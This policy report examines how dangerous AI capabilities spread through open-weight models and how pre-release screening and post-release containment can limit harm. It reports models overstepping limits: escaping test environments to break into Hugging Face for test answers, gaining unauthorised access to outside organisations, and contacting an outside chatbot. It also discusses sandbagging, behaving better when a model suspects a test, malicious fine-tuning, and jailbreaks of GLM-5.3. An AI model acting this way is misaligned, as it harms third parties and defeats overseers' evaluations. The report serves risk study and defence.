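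Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks $2^{4.4/5.5}$, or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. Mozilla found that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models, which would close the gap if that pace lasted. For hacking tasks, Lyptus Research found a doubling time and a lag of 5.7 months each, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, so closed models can handle hacking tasks about twice as long.

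These figures may understate the real lag. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, and these estimates can't include models that nobody outside the company has tested.

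The lag in a dangerous capability can differ from the lag in general capability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 seems to have lagged more on cyber tasks than in general. By Raschka's measure, it was only about three months behind overall at its release. But NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best US models completed 28.5.

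AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber capabilities, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, and the 7-month figure from simulated networks on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The networks had no active defenders. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their full ability. Barry reached a similar figure in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held. The open weights released in November matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

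Anthropic first restricted Mythos because it could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. That skill took about five months to reach an open-weight model. In September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their tests. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, but Barry also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capabilities.

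### A forecast from 2023

Pilz and colleagues had predicted much of this pattern. They described a model's performance $p$ as

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where $i$ is the money spent on training, $f_h$ converts money into computation, and $f_a$ converts computation into performance. They called the falling cost of a given performance the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance over time, which they called the performance effect. A dangerous capability then reaches the biggest spenders first, smaller companies later and individuals last. By that time the biggest spenders have moved on to something stronger.

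The access effect is clear in Epoch AI's data. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scores higher than the original GPT-4 from March 2023, although Epoch AI estimates that it took about a sixth as much computation to train.

The biggest spenders have also stayed ahead, as Pilz and colleagues expected. They thought rising budgets and unpublished algorithms would widen the lead. The lead in months has changed little. Epoch AI's average was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026, while AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities shrank. But when progress speeds up, the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

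The basic model fits individuals least well because it assumed that people could use only models they had trained themselves, and so would have to wait until training became cheap enough. Pilz and colleagues discussed published weights and theft as ways around that barrier, and publishing weights has since become routine. An attacker with a small budget has to wait only until a company first publishes the weights of a capable model, which happens long before the attacker could afford to train an equivalent.

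## Screening before release: how it works and what it misses

Once a capable model's weights are public, attackers can use it cheaply, so testing before release may be the last chance to stop a dangerous capability from spreading. The effectiveness of screening depends on how many dangerous models are tested and how many of those the tests detect.

### The steps of a screen

A screen begins with a particular threat, such as a novice using the model to make a known biological weapon. Testers cannot let anyone try this, so they give the model harmless tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes several such tests at OpenAI. For one test, biologists with doctorates wrote down laboratory procedures they had used themselves that were not available online. They then introduced mistakes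 and described what would go wrong, and the model had to find the cause.

Testers next try to draw out the model's full ability, which safety training can hide. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about making biological weapons because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI's researchers trained away the refusals and gave the model extra training in biology, it scored higher than human experts.

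The testers then compare the results with a threshold. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift", meaning real help beyond what they could get without it. No test score measures that directly. For the laboratory test, 12 other experts answered the same questions, and OpenAI used the score at their 80th percentile as a warning sign. A low score is easier to interpret than a high one, because a model that fails the harmless version probably can't help much with the real task, while a model that passes may still lack something an attacker needs.

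If the ability looks dangerous, testers attack the safeguards. When OpenAI gave AISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, AISI found seven "universal" attacks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI patched all seven, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. Finally, managers decide whether to release, alter, restrict or withhold the model, and they apply a stricter standard to open weights than to hosted access.

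### Testing with and without safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test every model both with and without its safeguards. The test without safeguards estimates what someone could do with the model after stealing it or getting past its protections. The test with safeguards estimates what an ordinary user could get from the hosted version.

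| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What the results permit |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability | Refuses dangerous requests | The model is probably safe to host, and its weights are probably safe to publish. |
| No dangerous ability | Complies | Release may be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model. |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses | Restricted hosted access may be safe. The developer must keep the weights private and protect them from theft. |
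| Dangerous ability | Complies | The developer should not release the model in any form until it has stronger safeguards. |

Bowen and colleagues tested four models for chemistry ability and for compliance with dangerous requests. They estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice questions, mild enough that the models almost never refused. GPT-4o and o1 scored 70 to 75 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45 percent. To measure compliance, they asked 39 open-ended questions that sounded more like requests from someone making a chemical weapon. GPT-4o complied with about half, while the other three complied with 10 to 15 percent.

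The conclusions depend heavily on the highest score considered acceptable. If that limit is 60 percent, o1 has a dangerous ability but good safeguards, so OpenAI should keep its weights private. If the limit is 80 percent, the same results would allow OpenAI to publish the weights. Bowen and colleagues chose both limits for illustration, and scores on a chemistry quiz are weak evidence of who could build a weapon.

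A developer can test whether a model is able to do serious harm and whether it reliably refuses to. Bowen and colleagues argue that running both tests helps the developer prepare for later models and for failures of the safeguards, though some people think a good result on either is enough. Running both also offers some protection against a mistake in either test. Each gives only a lower bound on the harm, since testers may fail to draw out an ability or to find the best attack.

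### Testing models meant for open release

Attackers can remove an open-weight model's refusals and retrain it until it is more dangerous than the version the developer tested. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues therefore retrained it as an attacker might, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero with little loss of ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and to find errors in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges, in which players break into a practice system to retrieve hidden data.

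The model's biology scores rose substantially, but it still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it led by a single point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level. The extra training made almost no difference to the model's hacking performance. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. On simulated networks, none of the models completed a task without hints.

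Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open models, because a release adds little danger if attackers can already download an equally capable model. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This comparison can mislead if every developer relies on it. Suppose each new model scores two points higher than the best existing open model. Each step looks small, but ten of them raise the best score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend also considering absolute risk, which calls for a fixed limit.

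Wallace and colleagues' test may also have underestimated what attackers could achieve, since it used small sets of training data and fairly simple tools. The result has dated more than the method. In August 2025, they found that every model they tested was well below the High level for hacking. About a year later, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was good at building sophisticated attacks.

### Sensitivity, coverage and false alarms

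A screen with a sensitivity of 90 percent misses one dangerous model in ten. If $n$ dangerous candidates go through it and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - s^n$$

where $s$ is the sensitivity. With 20 candidates, this is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88 percent. To bring it below 5 percent, the sensitivity would have to exceed 99.7 percent.

Some candidates may never face a screen at all. If $c$ is the coverage, the share of dangerous candidates that developers screen, then the share that passes is

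$$1 - cs$$

If screening covers 80 percent of dangerous candidates and detects 90 percent of those it covers, 28 percent of dangerous candidates pass. The table assumes 20 dangerous candidates, each with the same independent chance of being screened.

| Sensitivity | Coverage | Share that passes | Expected number that pass | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 10% | 2 | 88% |
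| 99% | 100% | 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 90% | 80% | 28% | 5.6 | 99.9% |
| 100% | 80% | 20% | 4 | 99% |

When coverage is 80 percent, a fifth of the dangerous models go unscreened, even if the test is perfect. The last column matters most for open-weight models, because a single published model can give everyone the dangerous capability. For hosted models, the expected number may be the better guide, since each developer can still restrict its own.

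The misses may not be independent, because developers use similar tests. In the extreme case, all 20 screens share one weakness, which has a 10 percent chance of letting every dangerous model through. The expected number that pass is still 2, and the chance that any passes falls from 88 to 10 percent, but if one passes, all 20 do. The 90 percent figure is only an illustration. To measure sensitivity, testers would need a set of models they already knew were dangerous.

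A screen can also stop harmless models. Suppose it flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones. If 20 of 100 candidates are dangerous, it stops 18 dangerous models and 8 harmless ones. If only 2 are dangerous, it stops about 2 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones, so most of the models it stops are harmless. Lowering the threshold for flagging a model catches more dangerous models but also stops more harmless ones. Each false alarm costs the developer revenue and deprives users of the model, including defenders who could have used it to find and fix software flaws.

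False alarms are as hard to recognise as misses, because nobody can observe whether a withheld model would have caused harm. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic announced on 30 June 2026 that the US government had lifted restrictions on Claude Fable 5, and users worldwide regained access the next day. Lifting the restrictions doesn't prove they were a mistake, since better safeguards or new information could also have justified the decision.

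### Models that suspect a test

Even a skilled tester may fail to draw out an ability if the model behaves differently during tests. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways a model can do this. It may deliberately do badly on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or it may appear safer and more cooperative than it is in real use.

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that a Llama model's internal activity differed between test prompts and prompts from real use. More recent models often mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) covers AISI's own pre-release tests. In 96 percent of runs in one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese-language article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*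 (凤凰网科技, 2026).

A model can suspect a test without changing what it does, so the 96 percent doesn't measure how often the results were wrong. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But Anthropic said little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Experiments described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) suggest that awareness makes models look safer. Removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced that behaviour.

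Most of this evidence is about how models behave, whereas a screen for dangerous capabilities mainly measures what they can do. A model's awareness of being tested would spoil that measurement only if the model failed on purpose. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but such signs may become rarer as models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI found that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve some maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

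### Gains after release

A test result that is correct on the day of release can be out of date a few months later, because people can make a model more capable without training a better one. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three ways to do this. People can give the model more computation while it works on an answer, add tools and scaffolding (software that organises the model's work into steps), or combine it with restricted assets, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

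Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first such system to discover a previously unknown software flaw. A new way of using extra computation let a small open-weight Qwen model match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. These improvements cost far less than training a new model, so many more people can attempt them, and anyone can copy a successful method. A developer can't try every combination before release and may not even have access to the restricted assets.

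Developers can allow for gains from new tools by leaving a safety margin. If the limit on a test is 60 points and a model scores 55, a new tool that adds 8 points takes it over the limit. The right margin is hard to choose because the gains vary so much. Wallace and colleagues found that letting gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and take the most common answer didn't help. They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but that many on a live network would probably attract attention. Goemans and colleagues expect elaborate scaffolding to help more as the underlying models improve.

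Goemans and colleagues argue that cheap improvements increase the number of people who can do something dangerous, even if the underlying model still limits what any tool can achieve and the maximum stays the same. They accept that most striking examples used models at or near the frontier. They suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, and retesting released models when new techniques appear.

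### Developers who do not screen

Better tests don't help if a developer releases a model without testing it. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' published reports in early 2025, they found no safety evaluation for DeepSeek's V3 and only a cursory one for Alibaba's Qwen-2. Meta had summarized its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in a single vague statement. Developers may test more than they report, and practices have changed since then. Z.AI, for instance, evaluated GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights, but the model's safeguards were easy to get past, so an evaluation doesn't guarantee a cautious release decision.

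Government testing also has gaps. It is voluntary in the United States, and the framework the White House completed in August 2026 applies to models with "state-of-the-art capabilities", according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*. Open models trail the best closed ones by several months, so an open model could match the hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos and still fall outside the framework.

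### Harm before release

Screening a model at release does not prevent harm that happens earlier. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, made this objection in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025. METR explains that crash tests make sense for cars because the danger comes from people using the product, whereas a powerful AI model can be dangerous as soon as it exists. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue unintended goals while it is still in internal use. Even if the developer stops using the model, it could still be stolen for as long as the developer keeps the weights.

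In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case of the third kind of harm. It had been testing several models' hacking ability in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to the test. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that nobody had told them to do this. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models.

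Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In August it found a fourth among test runs this search had missed, and a much wider search then found no others as serious. In all four, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), someone had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake, while the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access. AISI had a similar problem when it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing. In 9 of 43 runs, the model's unauthorised actions affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*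 (2026).

As these incidents show, testers switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability, so the most informative tests are also the most dangerous. OpenAI had left the usual safeguards off for this reason (OpenAI, 2026). The main model in the Hugging Face attack was also a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so screening tied to release would not have covered it.

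### Earlier and safer testing

METR still considers testing before release probably necessary, but recommends that developers also forecast a model's capabilities before training it and test for dangerous ones before many employees use it. Some developers have moved in this direction; Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, includes a review before internal use. Limited internal use can also expose what tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared when staff tried a model designed for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

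Testers can also make the test environment more secure. OpenAI now isolates risky tests more strictly and monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitors. The changes were also disruptive, and in late August OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

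AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident. By October it could resume most of its testing, with live monitoring, redesigned tests and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Some of these limits may make tests less realistic, since AISI had allowed internet access to give models the tools a real attacker would have.

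Outside evaluators can check a developer's work, but their findings depend on what the developer lets them see. Bowen and colleagues found that outside groups mostly tested models with the safeguards on, possibly because developers wouldn't give them any other version. Evaluators also face models that recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator, warns that such a model, if deceptive, may try to appear harmless during a test and then behave differently in use. Apollo expects this to become harder to detect as models become more capable.

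Two recent investigations show how much investigators' access can vary. After the Hugging Face attack, METR (2026) planned to spend two days at OpenAI with the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing.

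## Containment after release: what can still be stopped

Screening will miss some dangerous models, and others will become dangerous after release as people find new ways to use them. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out a plan for how developers should respond. They found little earlier public work on this, so they adapted the methods that computer security teams use to handle break-ins. The plan covers only models that stay on a developer's servers. They considered the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open weights.

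### The response cycle

A developer has to detect a problem, decide how serious it is, restrict access, and repair the weakness before restoring service. O'Brien and colleagues add an earlier preparation stage, in which the developer sets the thresholds that trigger a restriction, decides who can order one, and arranges fallbacks for customers who cannot do without the model.

In one invented scenario, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send per hour. AI agents that used to hit the limit a few minutes into each hour now run without interruption, and journalists discover that an opposition group is using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company's security team informs the authorities and restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. The company lifts the limit several months later, after the culprits have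 been identified and narrower restrictions added. Testing before release could easily have missed this danger, since it came from a later change in the terms of use.

Deciding to stop a model can take longer than detecting a problem with it. In September 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI exploited a fault in network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case 3 minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the task, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026, in Japanese). OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so the slow step is deciding to give the order. That decision is probably harder for a released model, because stopping it also cuts off paying customers.

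Developers can automate some restrictions to save time. O'Brien and colleagues recommend this where harm would spread quickly. They would also let staff impose restrictions manually, since automatic triggers may miss a new kind of problem.

### Tools for a hosted model

Most of the tools below come from O'Brien and colleagues' list.

| Tool | What the developer does | Main weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
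| Monitoring | Searches requests and outputs for signs of misuse | Skilled attackers can disguise their requests, and investigators may have too much data to review. |
| Identity checks | Asks customers to prove who they are, or keeps some abilities for approved users | People who use the model through another company's product are hard to identify. |
| Usage limits | Caps the number of prompts, users or automated actions | The caps also slow down legitimate heavy users. |
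| Feature limits | Filters outputs, or turns off web browsing or retraining | Products that rely on the feature stop working. |
| Account closure | Ends a user's access | The user can open another account. |
| Rollback | Returns to an earlier version of the model | The earlier version may have the same weakness. |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model off the market | Every customer loses it, including those who depend on it for essential services. |

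A model becomes harder to withdraw the longer it has been in use. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers could build products on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model once customers depend on it, especially if a less cautious rival is ready to take them. They recommend that developers' contracts reserve the right to restrict access.

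OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI blocks dangerous requests as they arrive and also investigates users afterwards. AI agents and human reviewers look for people who use its models for cyberattacks, distillation or work on biological weapons. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which helps when an attacker has split a project into harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI also limits some of its models' strongest cybersecurity and biology abilities to vetted users.

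Identity checks are becoming more common too. In April 2026, Anthropic was asking some users whose activity looked fraudulent or abusive for a government ID and a live selfie, according to Business Today (2026). In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommended wider checks on customers that are stricter where the risk is higher.

### What closing accounts achieves

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from countries Anthropic doesn't serve, so they provide little information about dangerous capabilities. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection, or the same people opening new accounts after each ban.

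A large group can also spread its activity over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 each. Many ordinary customers could reach that number, so a limit on each account would hardly have slowed the campaign. Closing the accounts also doesn't recover the outputs, which the developers can keep using for training.

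Response times matter most in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operation against about 30 organisations by a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state. After detecting the operation in mid-September 2025, Anthropic spent ten days mapping its extent and banning accounts as it identified them. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

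Attackers can do a lot in ten days. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, an attacker used a stolen customer key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the customer's identity would not have helped, because the key belonged to a legitimate customer. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the times may not be typical. Even so, closing an account often protects only later victims.

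Containment may have more time to work in biology because laboratory work remains to be done. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had banned accounts in five cases of research that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

### The race between growth and response

If the number of people who hold a capability doubles every week, a response that begins after two weeks faces 4 times as many people as at the start, and one that begins after six weeks faces 64 times as many.

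Suppose ten people know a trick for getting past a hosted model's safeguards, and their number doubles each week. Once the host responds, it closes three-quarters of the accounts involved each week. Doubling and then losing three-quarters leaves half as many users, so the number now halves weekly. If the host responds after two weeks, it faces 40 users and needs another two weeks to get back to ten, whereas if it responds after six weeks, it faces 640 and needs another six.

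Waiting three times as long to respond allows about 17 times as much misuse, even if the host's investigators can keep up with the larger caseload. Adding up the active users at the start of each week gives about 110 user-weeks of misuse with the early response and 1,910 with the late one. If the host closes only half the accounts each week, the number of active users never falls. Even if the host repairs the safeguard and stops everyone at once, a repair after two weeks would come after 30 user-weeks of misuse, and a repair after six weeks would come after 630.

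Reporting laws can shorten the part of the delay caused by secrecy. California's SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The table compares these deadlines with the delays in Anthropic's cases, assuming weekly doubling.

| Delay | Example | Holders for each original one |
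|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Reporting deadline in the RAISE Act | 1.3 |
| 10 days | Anthropic's investigation of the espionage campaign | 2.7 |
| 15 days | Reporting deadline in SB 53 | 4.4 |
| 3 weeks | Use of the stolen customer key | 8 |

The deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident. If that takes two weeks, the number of holders will have grown about 5-fold by New York's deadline and 18-fold by California's. A report also helps only if its recipients can act on it, for instance by warning likely victims or telling other hosts which trick to block.

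Some incidents never trigger a reporting deadline. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet California's threshold for mandatory reporting, state officials said, although OpenAI notified the European Union. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that reporting laws also cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Reports of near misses are especially useful against a growing threat because they can give a warning before any harm occurs.

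The US government also wants faster reports. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website, some in May and the rest in August. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). But developers can only report the incidents they notice.

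Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Restricting access should work best on a hosted model, because its provider can cut off European customers. Doing so would not stop someone outside the EU from using the same model to attack a European hospital.

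### What remains possible with open weights

Removing an open-weight model from hosting sites does not delete the copies people already have, and neither would a European Commission order to stop offering the model in the EU. Even limiting who receives a model can fail quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta's Llama leaked online one week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request.

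Governments could instead try to control the chips that run a model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that this is far harder than controlling training. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, housed in large data centres that governments can find and monitor, but running it takes only a few. To contain a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would therefore have to monitor even small groups of chips in every country that had them. They also could not prove to one another that they had deleted every copy. Barnett calls releasing such a model "almost impossible" to reverse, and concludes that never training it would cost far less.

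Barnett is writing about models that could cause a catastrophe or help to build others that could, and today's open models may not be that capable. The contrast between training and running a model is also less sharp for some of them. Most individuals would have to rent computing power to run Kimi K3, so cloud companies could check who those customers are and refuse some, much as the host of a closed model can. An attacker who has enough chips or a less careful supplier would escape the check. The check may also be useful only briefly, since models that fit on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind.

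Legal pressure works on people and companies that a government can identify. It can force a website to remove a model or a cloud company to check its customers, and the threat of prison can deter some would-be attackers. It does little about anonymous users or those in countries with looser rules. Bernardi and colleagues expect some countries to stay permissive even if others require safeguards.

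Open weights also make detection harder, because people who run a model on their own machines leave no record with the developer. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that open models running locally could power a computer worm, a program that copies itself between machines, and let it change its strategy as it spread. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites the worm in arguing that open models and AI agents need an independent system for reporting incidents. Such a system might reveal an attack sooner, but the developer could not stop the attack by closing an account.

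An open model can even weaken the containment of a closed one. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company's filters work well until a rival's model leaks and people use it to find ways past the filters faster than the company can block them. The company withdraws its own model completely because the attackers could also break into approved customers' accounts. It restores service only after using the leaked model to train better defences.

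### Defences that work wherever the capability is held

Bernardi and colleagues define societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they spread. They argue that adaptation will become more important as models become cheaper to train. Twenty-nine organisations had trained models with more computation than OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) by 2024, which is too many for a safety policy that relies on every developer being careful.

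Adaptation can interrupt an attack at several points. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails meant to trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords. Avoidance, as Bernardi and colleagues call it, makes the attempt harder, for example by keeping staff contact details private. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company could train its staff to spot such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage from a successful theft. The company might have stored false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer can't tell which designs to trust.

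For power grids and other essential infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest measures such as better intrusion detection, spare capacity and plans for rapid repair. None of these depends on knowing which model the attacker used. The researchers offer them as illustrations and do not claim that any particular one works.

Patching a software flaw protects against every attacker who would have used it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief opportunity to use AI for patching before similar abilities become widely available to attackers. But a patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can use AI to turn a published fix into a working attack, as Ament and colleagues did with Firefox.

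Some defences may lose value as attackers automate their work. An espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to Russia used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malicious software, and to rewrite any that was detected until it no longer was. This undermines defences that rely on recognising known programs, but does much less against a repaired flaw or a rule that two people must approve a transfer.

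Suppliers can help prevent biological and chemical attacks by refusing suspicious orders, and hospitals can reduce the harm from an attack if they have stocks of medicines and staff trained to use them.

There is little evidence on how well any of this would work against advanced AI. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring a country's vulnerability, its ability to cope with a sudden shock and its ability to adapt over the longer term in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. Applying this to Australia, they found possible improvements, such as larger medical stockpiles and checks on purchases of chemical and biological materials. But they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. Citing the first *International AI Safety Report*, they describe evidence on the effectiveness of technical and policy measures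 as still emerging.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. Waiting to adapt is particularly risky because adaptation can be slow. Bernardi and colleagues compare it to road safety in Britain, where pedestrian casualties rose and later fell, partly thanks to speed limits and public campaigns. Open models catch up with closed ones at hacking within months, which leaves little time to replace old software in hospitals and power stations. Governments can reduce the risk of acting early by starting with measures that are useful anyway, such as repairing software, which also stops ordinary criminals, and building medical stockpiles, which also help in natural epidemics.

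## When the two together do more than the sum of their effects

How much screening and containment each add depends on what the other would have prevented anyway.

### A test for the combination

An analyst who wants to judge the combination has to estimate the harm in four situations: with neither measure ($H_0$), with screening alone ($H_S$), with containment alone ($H_C$) and with both ($H_B$). The combination does more than the sum of its parts, or is superadditive, when

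$$H_0 - H_B > (H_0 - H_S) + (H_0 - H_C)$$

Here $H$ can be expected harm, expected shortfall or the probability of a catastrophe, and the result can differ between them.

Medical researchers use the same test for pairs of treatments. Nova, Fazia and Bernardinelli (2024), in *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors*, applied it to trials of statins and blood pressure drugs with 27,020 participants. The risk of a major cardiovascular event was 4.1 percent with neither drug, 3.3 percent with one alone, 3.9 percent with the other alone, and 2.7 percent with both. Taking both reduced the risk by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the two separate reductions added together. But the margin of error was wide enough that there may have been no interaction, and simulations showed that even 30,000 participants can be too few to detect a small one. Nobody can run such a trial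 on AI catastrophes, so any case for superadditivity has to rest mainly on how screening and containment work.

A combination can also pass the test without being the best use of a budget. *Analysis of drug combinations* gives an example with two similar drugs, each of which has 25 percent of the maximum effect at a dose of 4. If the two doses together had an effect of 60 percent, they would exceed the 50 percent sum of their separate effects. But a dose of 8 of either drug alone, the same total dose, has an effect of 91 percent.

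### Why independent measures fall short of the sum

Two measures that work independently do less than the sum of their separate effects. If screening prevents 60 percent of the expected harm and containment halves whatever remains, 20 percent is left. Cuts of 60 and 50 percent therefore make 80 percent, not 110. For cuts of $a$ and $b$, the joint cut is

$$1 - (1-a)(1-b) = a + b - ab$$

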